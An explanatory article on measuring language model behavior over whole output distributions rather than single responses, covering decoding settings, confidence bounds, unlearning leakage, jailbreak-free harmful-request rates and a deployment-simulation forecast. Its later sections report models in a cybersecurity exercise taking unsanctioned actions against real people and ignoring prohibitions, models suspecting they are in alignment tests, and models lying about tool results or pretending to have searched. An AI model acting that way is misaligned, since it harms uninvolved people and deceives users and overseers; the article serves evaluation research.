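# Evaluating a language model's full output distribution instead of sampled responses

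## What an output distribution is and what one response shows of it

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it. Chat assistants built on these models usually compose an answer by drawing at random from those probabilities, so the same question may get a refusal in one conversation and a full answer in the next. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model, with fixed settings, assigns to all possible responses to one prompt. A sample is one response drawn at random from that distribution.

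Companies, government institutes and academic researchers test language models to find out what they can do and how often they do something harmful. Most tests use one or a few responses to each prompt, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Some want claims about safety and capability to describe the full output distribution. Others prefer one response to each of many realistic prompts, a single answer that anybody can reproduce, or a record of what happens over many attempts. They disagree partly because these approaches measure different quantities. The differences are visible in a model small enough to write out in full.

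### From tokens to whole responses

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, puts the typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives the next-token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit.

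The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the chain rule of probability gives

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "no", "well" and "yes", and always stops after two. A user asks it for something it should decline. For the first token, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.5, "well" 0.4 and "yes" 0.1. The probabilities for the second token depend on the first, and the nine possible responses have the following probabilities.

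| First token | then "no" | then "well" | then "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" (0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| "well" (0.4) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |
| "yes" (0.1) | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |

The nine products sum to one, and together they are the output distribution for this prompt. Nobody can make such a table for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Sampling is still easy, because drawing one token after another from the next-token probabilities is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole response from the output distribution, as *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) points out.

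### Decoding settings

The software can change the next-token probabilities before using them. Decoding settings are the rules for turning these probabilities into text, and three are common.

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before softmax, which is equivalent to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A T below one shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a T above one shifts it toward the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies with the shape of the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, presents this as top-p's advantage over a fixed k.

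Developers use cut-offs to exclude implausible tokens, because every later token builds on them. If each step carries a 3% chance of an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, according to a calculation in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Adjusting the temperature alone does not help much, because only a cut-off can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero.

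Applied to the toy model, the settings give these results:

| Decoding settings | "no no" | "well no" | Any response ending in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 30.0% | 36.0% | 11.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46.6% | 37.8% | 3.3% |
| Temperature 2 | 20.2% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 37.0% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
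| Most probable token every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The claim that this model never ends on "yes" is true at k = 2 and false at temperature 1, even with the same prompt. A claim about "the model's distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it names the decoding settings. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for computing bounds on the probability of a model's outputs, states that these settings "define the effective distribution over which verification occurs". Temperature can also change how responses rank by probability, because it is applied to each token rather than to the whole response. In this example, "well no" is the most likely response at temperature 1, but "no no" overtakes it at 0.5.

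Evaluators outside the companies cannot always choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that requests that set temperature, top-k or top-p can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that the service ignores custom values for all three. Ignored values are a bigger problem for testing than errors, because an evaluator could request temperature zero, receive an ordinary response and report a setting that was never applied. The evaluator can accurately report only that the response was produced under the provider's own settings on that day, which may be unknown.

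### Greedy decoding and the most probable response

The last row of the table is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It is the same as top-k sampling with k = 1. People also call it temperature zero, although the softmax formula is undefined at T = 0 and software has to treat that setting as a special case. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so it returns the same response each time unless small numerical differences between runs change which token is chosen.

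This response is not always the model's most probable one. In the toy model, greedy decoding picks "no" as the first token, because "no" has a probability of 0.5 and "well" has 0.4, and then picks "no" again. The resulting response has a probability of 0.30, while "well no" has 0.36. Greedy decoding misses "well no" because it picks the first token without considering what can follow, and "no" is very likely to follow "well". Welleck and colleagues therefore class greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable response.

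The most probable response is not necessarily a typical one either. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it is still extremely unlikely to occur. Similarly, if the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the greedy response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so users who receive samples at temperature 1 will rarely see it. Its content may still be common even if its exact wording is rare. The toy model's greedy response ends in "no", as do 68% of its samples. Whether the greedy response is misleading therefore depends on how one groups responses.

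### Judges and behavior probability

A judge does that sorting. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response shows the behavior under study. The behavior probability is the probability that one response to a given prompt shows the behavior. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that the judge would flag. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the same sum for meanings in general. For example, the probability that a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with France is the summed probability of all the strings that mean France.

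If the judge in the toy case flags any response whose last word is "yes", the behavior probability at temperature 1 is 0.05 + 0.008 + 0.06 = 0.118. If the judge instead flags any response containing "yes", the probability is 0.158. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the behavior probability query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it elicitation probability.

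The mathematics usually takes the judge as given. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024), for example, assumes a perfect oracle. In practice, researchers have to choose how the judge scores responses and which scores count as harmful. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two AI judges label responses from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 876 harmful requests, each sent under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The share of requests whose label changed between combinations was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. A reported behavior probability should therefore specify the judge as well as the decoding settings.

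### Which prompt arrives and which response the model draws

A behavior probability concerns one prompt. Users send many, and the deployment rate is the average behavior probability over the prompts that they actually send. Chance therefore enters twice: in which prompt arrives, and in which response the model draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity:

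total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences between prompts, and prediction variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Averaging over more responses per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. Prediction variance was typically the larger of the two when Wang compared pairs of models on the same benchmark questions. Those benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and programming, so the finding may not hold for rare harmful behavior.

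Two hypothetical models show why the split matters. Model A misbehaves with 1% probability on every prompt. Model B misbehaves every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a deployment rate of 1% and the same total variance, but A's variance is entirely between responses to the same prompt, while B's is entirely between prompts. An evaluator who takes one response from each of many prompts cannot tell the two models apart. Taking ten responses to each prompt would quickly distinguish them.

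### The quantity and its estimate

For a given model, prompt, decoding settings and judge, the behavior probability is a fixed but usually unknown number. An evaluator can estimate it from the share of flagged responses in a set of samples, but a fresh set would give a different estimate. In the toy model at temperature 1, the true probability of a response ending in "yes" is 11.8%, yet about 28% of the time a set of ten samples contains no such response and the estimate is zero. Statisticians use confidence bounds to estimate how large the true value could plausibly be.

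An evaluator learns very little about a behavior's probability from one sample. If the judge is right, a flagged response shows only that the probability is above zero, and an unflagged response shows only that it is below one.

### At least one occurrence in many responses

Let p be the behavior probability. A single response avoids the behavior with probability 1 − p, and k independent responses all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them shows it is therefore

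1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is one in a million and k is a million, the expected number of occurrences is k × p = 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average is one because some sets of a million responses contain several occurrences, while about 37% contain none. It takes about three million responses to raise the chance of at least one to 95%. In a footnote on this case, Angell and colleagues approximate the formula for that chance by k × p and get 1, which is the expected count. The expected count is close to the chance of at least one occurrence only when it is much smaller than one.

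The same arithmetic explains their results for 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Greedy decoding gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Even a request with a behavior probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in that many samples.

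The formula requires independent responses with the same p. It does not cover a user who keeps asking within one conversation, because each exchange becomes part of the next prompt. For single responses to n different prompts, Jones and colleagues multiply the chances that each response avoids the behavior and subtract the product from 1, which gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). An average over prompts cannot replace p when all the attempts go to one prompt. For example, if we pick a prompt at random and draw 100 responses to it, the probability of at least one misbehavior is 63% for model A and still 1% for model B.

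### Four sentences about one model

An evaluator who writes "the model refused" is reporting how one judge read one response to one prompt. The result should recur under greedy decoding, but a sampled response is one draw from the model's output distribution, so a single refusal is consistent with almost any probability of refusing.

"The model refuses in 99.9% of responses to this prompt" is a claim about an output distribution. It means that the model has a 0.1% probability of doing something other than refusing, given this prompt, these decoding settings and this judge. That probability may be much higher or lower for other prompts.

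"The model misbehaves in 1 of 50,000 real conversations" is a deployment rate, counting each conversation as one prompt and one response. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day should expect about 20 cases a day. An evaluator can't tell from the rate alone whether those cases come from a few prompts on which the model misbehaves nearly every time or are spread thinly over all prompts.

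"No one succeeded in 1,000 attempts" describes one test by particular people, who probably changed their prompts as they went along, so the attempts may not share a single probability p. Even if every attempt had been an independent response to the prompt with the 99.9% refusal rate, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row would have been about 37%, so an evaluator could truthfully report both that refusal rate and no successes in 1,000 attempts for the same prompt.

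## The view that claims should be about the distribution

Researchers who want safety claims to describe the output distribution point out that users usually receive sampled responses, so a model can pass a test that uses greedy decoding and still give users different responses. Scholten and colleagues built the first formal framework for evaluating a language model's output distribution and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

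Their argument is strongest for harms that are serious even when they are rare. A model that gives out a password or a social security number in a small fraction of its responses can do as much damage as one that does so routinely. Rare behavior also matters more when models are heavily used, and Angell and colleagues point out that people send language models billions of queries a day.

On this view, a developer should write "with these decoding settings, the probability that a response to this prompt reveals the password is below 0.5%, at 99% confidence" rather than "the model does not reveal the password". The argument depends on how the company serves the model. If every user received greedy responses, a greedy test would describe what users get.

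### Four bounds computed from samples

Scholten and colleagues developed their framework mainly for unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, but keeps its other abilities. Developers usually check the result by asking about the removed knowledge and scoring the greedy response. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Scholten and colleagues gave the example of asking an unlearned model who Harry Potter's best friends are. The greedy response is "Frank and Sarah", so the model passes, but one of its sampled responses is the correct answer, "Ron and Hermione".

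In their procedure, the evaluator draws n responses to one prompt, scores each from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak), and computes an upper confidence bound from the scores. This bound lies above the true value in at least a stated share, 1 − α, of repeated tests. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the output distribution.

The binary leakage bound is for judges that give only two verdicts, leak or no leak. If S of the n responses leak, then

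M_bin = the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool since 1934. It is the leak probability at which a test would find S or fewer leaks with probability exactly α. Scholten and colleagues set α to 0.01 and normally draw 1,024 responses. With those choices, the bound is 0.45% if the test finds no leaks, about 2% if it finds 10, and about 10% if it finds 80.

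Other judges give a score on a scale. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of a reference answer's wording recurs in the same order in the response. For such scores, the general leakage bound limits the probability that a response scores above a threshold x:

Pr(score > x) ≤ 1 − F_n(x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here F_n(x) is the share of sampled responses that score at most x, so 1 − F_n(x) is the share that score above it. The last term is a safety margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed shares can differ from the true ones at all thresholds at once. An evaluator can therefore choose the threshold after seeing the data, but the margin is wide. With 1,024 responses and α at 0.01, it is 4.7 percentage points, so even a test in which no response scores above the threshold gives a bound of 4.7%, about ten times the binary bound. An evaluator who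 fixes the threshold in advance can count every score above it as a leak and use the binary bound instead.

The remaining two bounds are on the mean and the standard deviation of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals one minus the area under the true cumulative curve F. Lowering the observed curve by the safety margin therefore gives the largest mean that fits the samples. For 1,024 responses, this is about 5 points above the sample mean. To bound the standard deviation, the calculation divides the scale into intervals and finds the largest squared distance between each interval and any mean that the samples allow. It then weights those distances by the least favorable shares of responses within the margin. The standard deviation matters because two models with the same average leakage can differ greatly in how often they leak a lot.

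For everyday use during development, Scholten and colleagues propose a simpler number, the expectation-deviation score, which comes with no guarantee. In their unlearning experiments, it is the sample mean plus two sample standard deviations.

### What unlearned models still reveal

One test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget everything about Harry Potter. Scholten and colleagues counted a response as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. The model seemed to have lost the knowledge when judged by its greedy responses, but the binary leakage bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

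That result alone could mean very little, because an upper bound can be high when a model leaks often or when an evaluator has drawn few samples. Even with no leaks, 29 responses give a 95% bound of about 10%, and 43 responses give a bound slightly above 10% at the 99% level used here. The paper's appendix specifies 1,024 responses for every experiment unless stated otherwise, and the description of the Harry Potter test gives no other number. With 1,024 responses, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 or more of them leak. So on more than a third of the questions, the model that was supposed to have forgotten the material produced the keyword in at least about one of every 13 responses.

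Some of those hits may be guesses, since a model that had never read the books would also produce a few of the keywords. All the samples came from top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so the measured rates do not cover a service that samples without a cut-off.

The evidence from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, is weaker. Researchers teach a model about these authors and then make it forget some of them, so they know exactly what it should have forgotten. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the small model Phi-1.5 after five unlearning methods; lower scores are better.

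| Unlearning method | Greedy response | Mean of samples | Standard deviation | Expectation-deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| NPO with the framework's own additions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

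The average sample does not leak more than the greedy response for any of the methods. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy score matches the average for gradient ascent and gradient difference. A greedy test does not measure the spread, however. The expectation-deviation score is higher than the greedy score in the first four rows because it adds two standard deviations to the mean. A ROUGE-L score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the secret leaked, because a wrong answer scores above zero if it shares ordinary words with the reference.

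The spread can still matter for individual questions. When Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to a single TOFU question, they found pairs of methods with identical greedy scores but clearly different distributions of sampled scores.

The last row of the table shows the paper's own remedy, which adds a training term that reduces the randomness of the next-token probabilities on questions about the forgotten material, and sets the temperature to zero when the model's average confidence in a response exceeds 0.9. The sampled responses then score almost the same as the greedy one. A developer can make a greedy test adequate by narrowing the distribution in this way, but has to draw samples to check whether it worked.

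### Harmful requests

Scholten and colleagues repeated the procedure on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, with three small models: Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Greedy responses generally made the models look robust, but the binary bounds from sampling did not. Average toxicity was also higher under sampling than under greedy decoding. A greedy test can therefore understate the average as well as the spread, although it did not understate the average on TOFU.

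Angell and colleagues used newer models and about ten times as many samples. They gave their 313 harmful requests, none of them worded to get around refusals, to Llama 3.1 8B and four other models with safety training. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
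| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding barely separates the last four models, which gave harmful responses to five, five, three and one of the 313 requests. Differences that small could easily be due to which requests the test contains. After 10,000 samples, Llama 3.1 8B had given a harmful response to about four times as many requests as Olmo. Angell and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but that the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

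However, the second column counts a request even if only one response in 10,000 was harmful. The gap between the columns therefore shows that a greedy refusal is no evidence that the risk is negligible for a service with many users, but greedy decoding may still have represented the typical response accurately.

Errors by the judge could also inflate the second column. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges are fallible, and with this many samples even rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The results for Olmo limit how much this can explain. If the judge's false alarm rate was the same for every model, it could not have been much above 2 in 100,000, because only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had a flagged response. At that rate, false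 alarms could explain all of Olmo's 17.9%, but only a minor part of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Refusals that change between runs

Some requests produce different decisions within far fewer samples. Besides Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen tested three other models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the same 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18.3% of requests with Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% with Qwen2.5 7B and 27.8% with Qwen3 8B, compared with 27.3% for Llama with the same judge.

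These figures mix two kinds of variation. Changing the seed gives another draw from the same output distribution, while changing the temperature changes the distribution itself. If a model refuses a request at temperature 0.3 and complies at temperature 1, the temperature change alone may explain the difference, so the two responses do not show that either distribution contains both outcomes.

Larsen's separate results for each temperature are better evidence. At temperature 1, with only the seed changing, the share of requests whose label changed ranged from 12.6% (Gemma 3) to 23.6% (Llama 3.1). These rates are lower than the pooled ones partly because five responses are less likely than 20 to include different labels, so the gap does not measure the effect of temperature.

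At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, between 4.9% and 12.0% of labels still changed. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in how graphics processors compute. Across seeds, 73.4% of Llama 3.1's greedy responses matched word for word, but only 17.6% of Qwen2.5's did. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding on such a system still sees one of several possible responses.

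Not every change of label is a change from safe to unsafe. Averaged over the four models, the pooled rate is 24.9% with three labels. It falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Unclear policy also seems to contribute. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were.

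In the same study, one response at temperature 1 agreed with the majority label of five responses 94.2% of the time, so a single response is a fairly good guide to what these models usually do. But under a majority rule, a request counts as refused even if two of the five responses complied, and an evaluator concerned with the distribution wants to know about those two.

### One incident replayed many times

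The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently followed up a single alarming transcript by reporting how often the behavior occurred. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, models it was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* records such actions in 10 of 122 runs of the same challenge across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs came from its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. The actions caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

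The most serious run left one long transcript, which was not enough to tell whether the model's conduct was typical or a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore restarted the run just before a key step. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and let it continue in a simulation without internet access. They also varied how many clarifications it received that the person affected was real and unconnected with the exercise, using nine levels from 0 to 16. They ran 25 replays at each level, or 225 per model. Across ten models, 42% of replays ended with the model continuing the unsanctioned activity, counting preparation for it.

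Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained an explicit prohibition, it continued in 3 of 25. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 did not continue in any of its 225 replays. With one replay per condition, the investigators could have reported only that a model continued or stopped. With 25, they can estimate at 95% confidence that Mythos 5 continues more than about 89% of the time without the prohibition and between about 3% and 31% of the time with it. The prohibition clearly made a large difference, but it is uncertain how often the model would still ignore it.

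These rates apply to one starting point. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole incident is the probability of reaching that point multiplied by the probability of continuing from it, and the replays estimate only the second factor. To cover other situations, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran most models through each one three to five times. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage of misconduct in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, or one run in 300, which a single run per scenario would probably have missed. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test.

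### Samples as evidence for a claim about the distribution

All of these studies drew samples, and none wrote out an output distribution, but samples can be evidence for a claim about the whole distribution. Similarly, a pollster who interviews 1,000 voters uses the interviews as evidence for a claim about the whole electorate. Evaluating the distribution therefore differs from ordinary testing in what the claim is about, not just in the number of responses.

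An evaluator who reports "no leaks in 1,024 responses" is describing a completed test, and the statement stays true whatever the model does next. "The leak probability is below 0.45% at 99% confidence" is a claim about the distribution, so further samples could cast doubt on it. Samples drawn under the settings that users get are relevant to this second claim, but repeating the greedy response a thousand times adds almost no evidence beyond the first response.

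The skeptic has a stronger point about very small probabilities. A practical number of samples can't distinguish a leak probability of one in a billion from zero. Claims about probabilities that small need either exact calculation or a method such as importance sampling, which produces rare outputs more often and corrects the estimate accordingly. Angell and colleagues checked importance sampling estimates against their counts from 10,000 samples.

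Another limit is that the framework deals with one prompt at a time. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that covering every possible input would take too much computation. In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang sample several rewordings of each question as well as several responses. But rewordings of a test question may differ from what users ask, and every extra response to one prompt takes computation that an evaluator could have used on a new prompt.

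## The view that one response from each of many realistic prompts is enough

Some evaluators would use all of that computation on new prompts. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the deployment rate, which is how often the model will misbehave in use. An evaluator can estimate this rate without knowing the behavior probability of any single prompt. The evaluator draws prompts at random from real traffic, samples one response to each, and reports the share that the judge flags. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the deployment rate, though any particular test may come out too high or too low.

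A developer cannot use prompts chosen because they cause trouble to estimate how many users will see a violation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), about 18% of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category broke the company's rules on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. On conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the estimate for harassment was 0.056% of responses, about 300 times lower. The difficult set can still show whether a new model handles such conversations better than an old one.

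### Why a new prompt is worth more than a repeated one

Suppose the evaluator draws N prompts and takes K responses to each. For a prompt with behavior probability p, the share of flagged responses has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K. Let B be the variance of p between prompts, and let W be the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance within a prompt. The two sources of variation add up, and averaging over N independently drawn prompts divides their sum by N:

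variance of the estimate = (B + W/K) / N

Miller (2024) gave this decomposition for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. B and W correspond to the data variance and prediction variance in Wang's identity.

Extra prompts reduce both terms of the variance. If the evaluator samples M responses in total, then N = M/K and the variance becomes (K × B + W)/M. This increases with K whenever prompts differ in their behavior probabilities, so K = 1 is best.

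One response per prompt also makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. B and W always add up to r(1 − r), where r is the deployment rate, so at K = 1 the variance is r(1 − r)/M. The evaluator can estimate it from the share of flagged responses, without knowing how the misbehavior is distributed over prompts.

Suppose the behavior has probability 0.1 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, so the deployment rate is 0.001. Then B is 0.000099 and W is 0.0009. The table shows the standard error, the square root of the variance, for different ways of dividing 100,000 responses among prompts.

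| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.00010 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.00033 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00100 |

With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator expects 10 bad ones but could easily draw 7 or 13, and repeating the same prompts does not correct for that. With 100 prompts, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, and the evaluator has a 37% chance of drawing no bad prompts. An evaluator who samples 100 responses per prompt would need almost 1.1 million responses to match the precision of the first row.

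An evaluator who repeats prompts can also overstate the precision by pooling all the responses as if they were independent, which Miller warns against. In the third row, that mistake would give a standard error of about 0.0001, less than a third of the correct figure. Related prompts cause the same problem. When Miller grouped the questions of a reading test by the passage they referred to, the standard error tripled. A sample of traffic with many messages from one user or one conversation could also be less informative than the same number of independent messages.

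The single response has to be sampled with the settings that users get. Greedy decoding would remove the variance within prompts, but it can shift the average score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across true-or-false questions. Its average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 under greedy decoding, so even an unlimited number of greedy responses would overestimate the score for users who receive samples at temperature 1.

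### When repeated responses are better

The argument assumes that new prompts are available without extra effort or expense. Many test sets are small and fixed, so the only way to use more computation is to raise K. Miller gives the example of comparing two models on 198 questions. With one response per question from each model, the test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points, and with ten it can detect 7.5. Repetition is worthwhile in that case, although by the same formula, 1,980 different questions with one response each would reduce the detectable difference to about 4.2 points. If the claim is only about those 198 questions and not the wider population they came from, B drops out and the error depends only on the total number of responses.

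Preparing a new prompt can also take much more work than sampling another response. A coding task, for example, may require the evaluator to reconstruct the files a user was working on. If preparing one prompt takes as much work as sampling c responses, the most efficient K is about √(c × W/B). For the prompts in the table, c = 10 gives nine or ten responses per prompt.

Finally, an evaluator may want to know something other than the deployment rate. To find the prompts on which a model fails half the time, or to check whether a particular password can leak, the evaluator has to sample many responses to the same prompt.

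### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried the one-response design on its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from recent conversations with a model already in use. They pick user messages at random and use each conversation, up to and including the chosen message, as a prompt. The unreleased model then writes the next response.

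An automated audit then searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add any that matter and finalize the instructions for each category's AI judge. The share of responses that a judge flags is the forecast rate for its category. After release, the same judges label responses from real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including harassment, sexual content, invented facts and false statements about what a tool had returned. The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, developer access, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the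 rates don't cover those uses.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. They expected the simulation to forecast rates better than either the previous model's rates or estimates from the company's difficult test prompts. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behavior to occur at a rate above about 0.003%. They first registered forecasts before the release in March, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

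### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and the other nine are retrospective.

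The detailed results narrow the gap somewhat. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism, where no model gave any violating response, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance.

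Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a simple forecast can get a high correlation here, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and most stay common or rare from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

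The registered test supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, and the simulation did not beat the previous model's rates overall (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of 20 categories. It did best where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. The results were uneven, as these examples from GPT-5.4 show, in flagged responses per 100,000.

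| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviors, so the rows for fabricated facts and lying about tools largely decided the test. The simulation would have had the better total score without the first row, and would have lost much more clearly without the second. A developer relying on the old rates would have missed a threefold increase in lying about tools, which is the kind of change a pre-release test should catch.

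The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 comparable categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. As they had predicted, the audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of misbehavior. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

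The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say that an audit of simulated responses would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. So the method could find a new behavior in one model and still badly misjudge how often it occurs in a later one.

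### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

Errors of this size are too large to be sampling noise. For fabricated facts, even a simulation of 40,000 responses would have had a standard error of only about 18 per 100,000, and the forecast was off by 195. The variance formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between the simulation and the real service or between old and new prompts.

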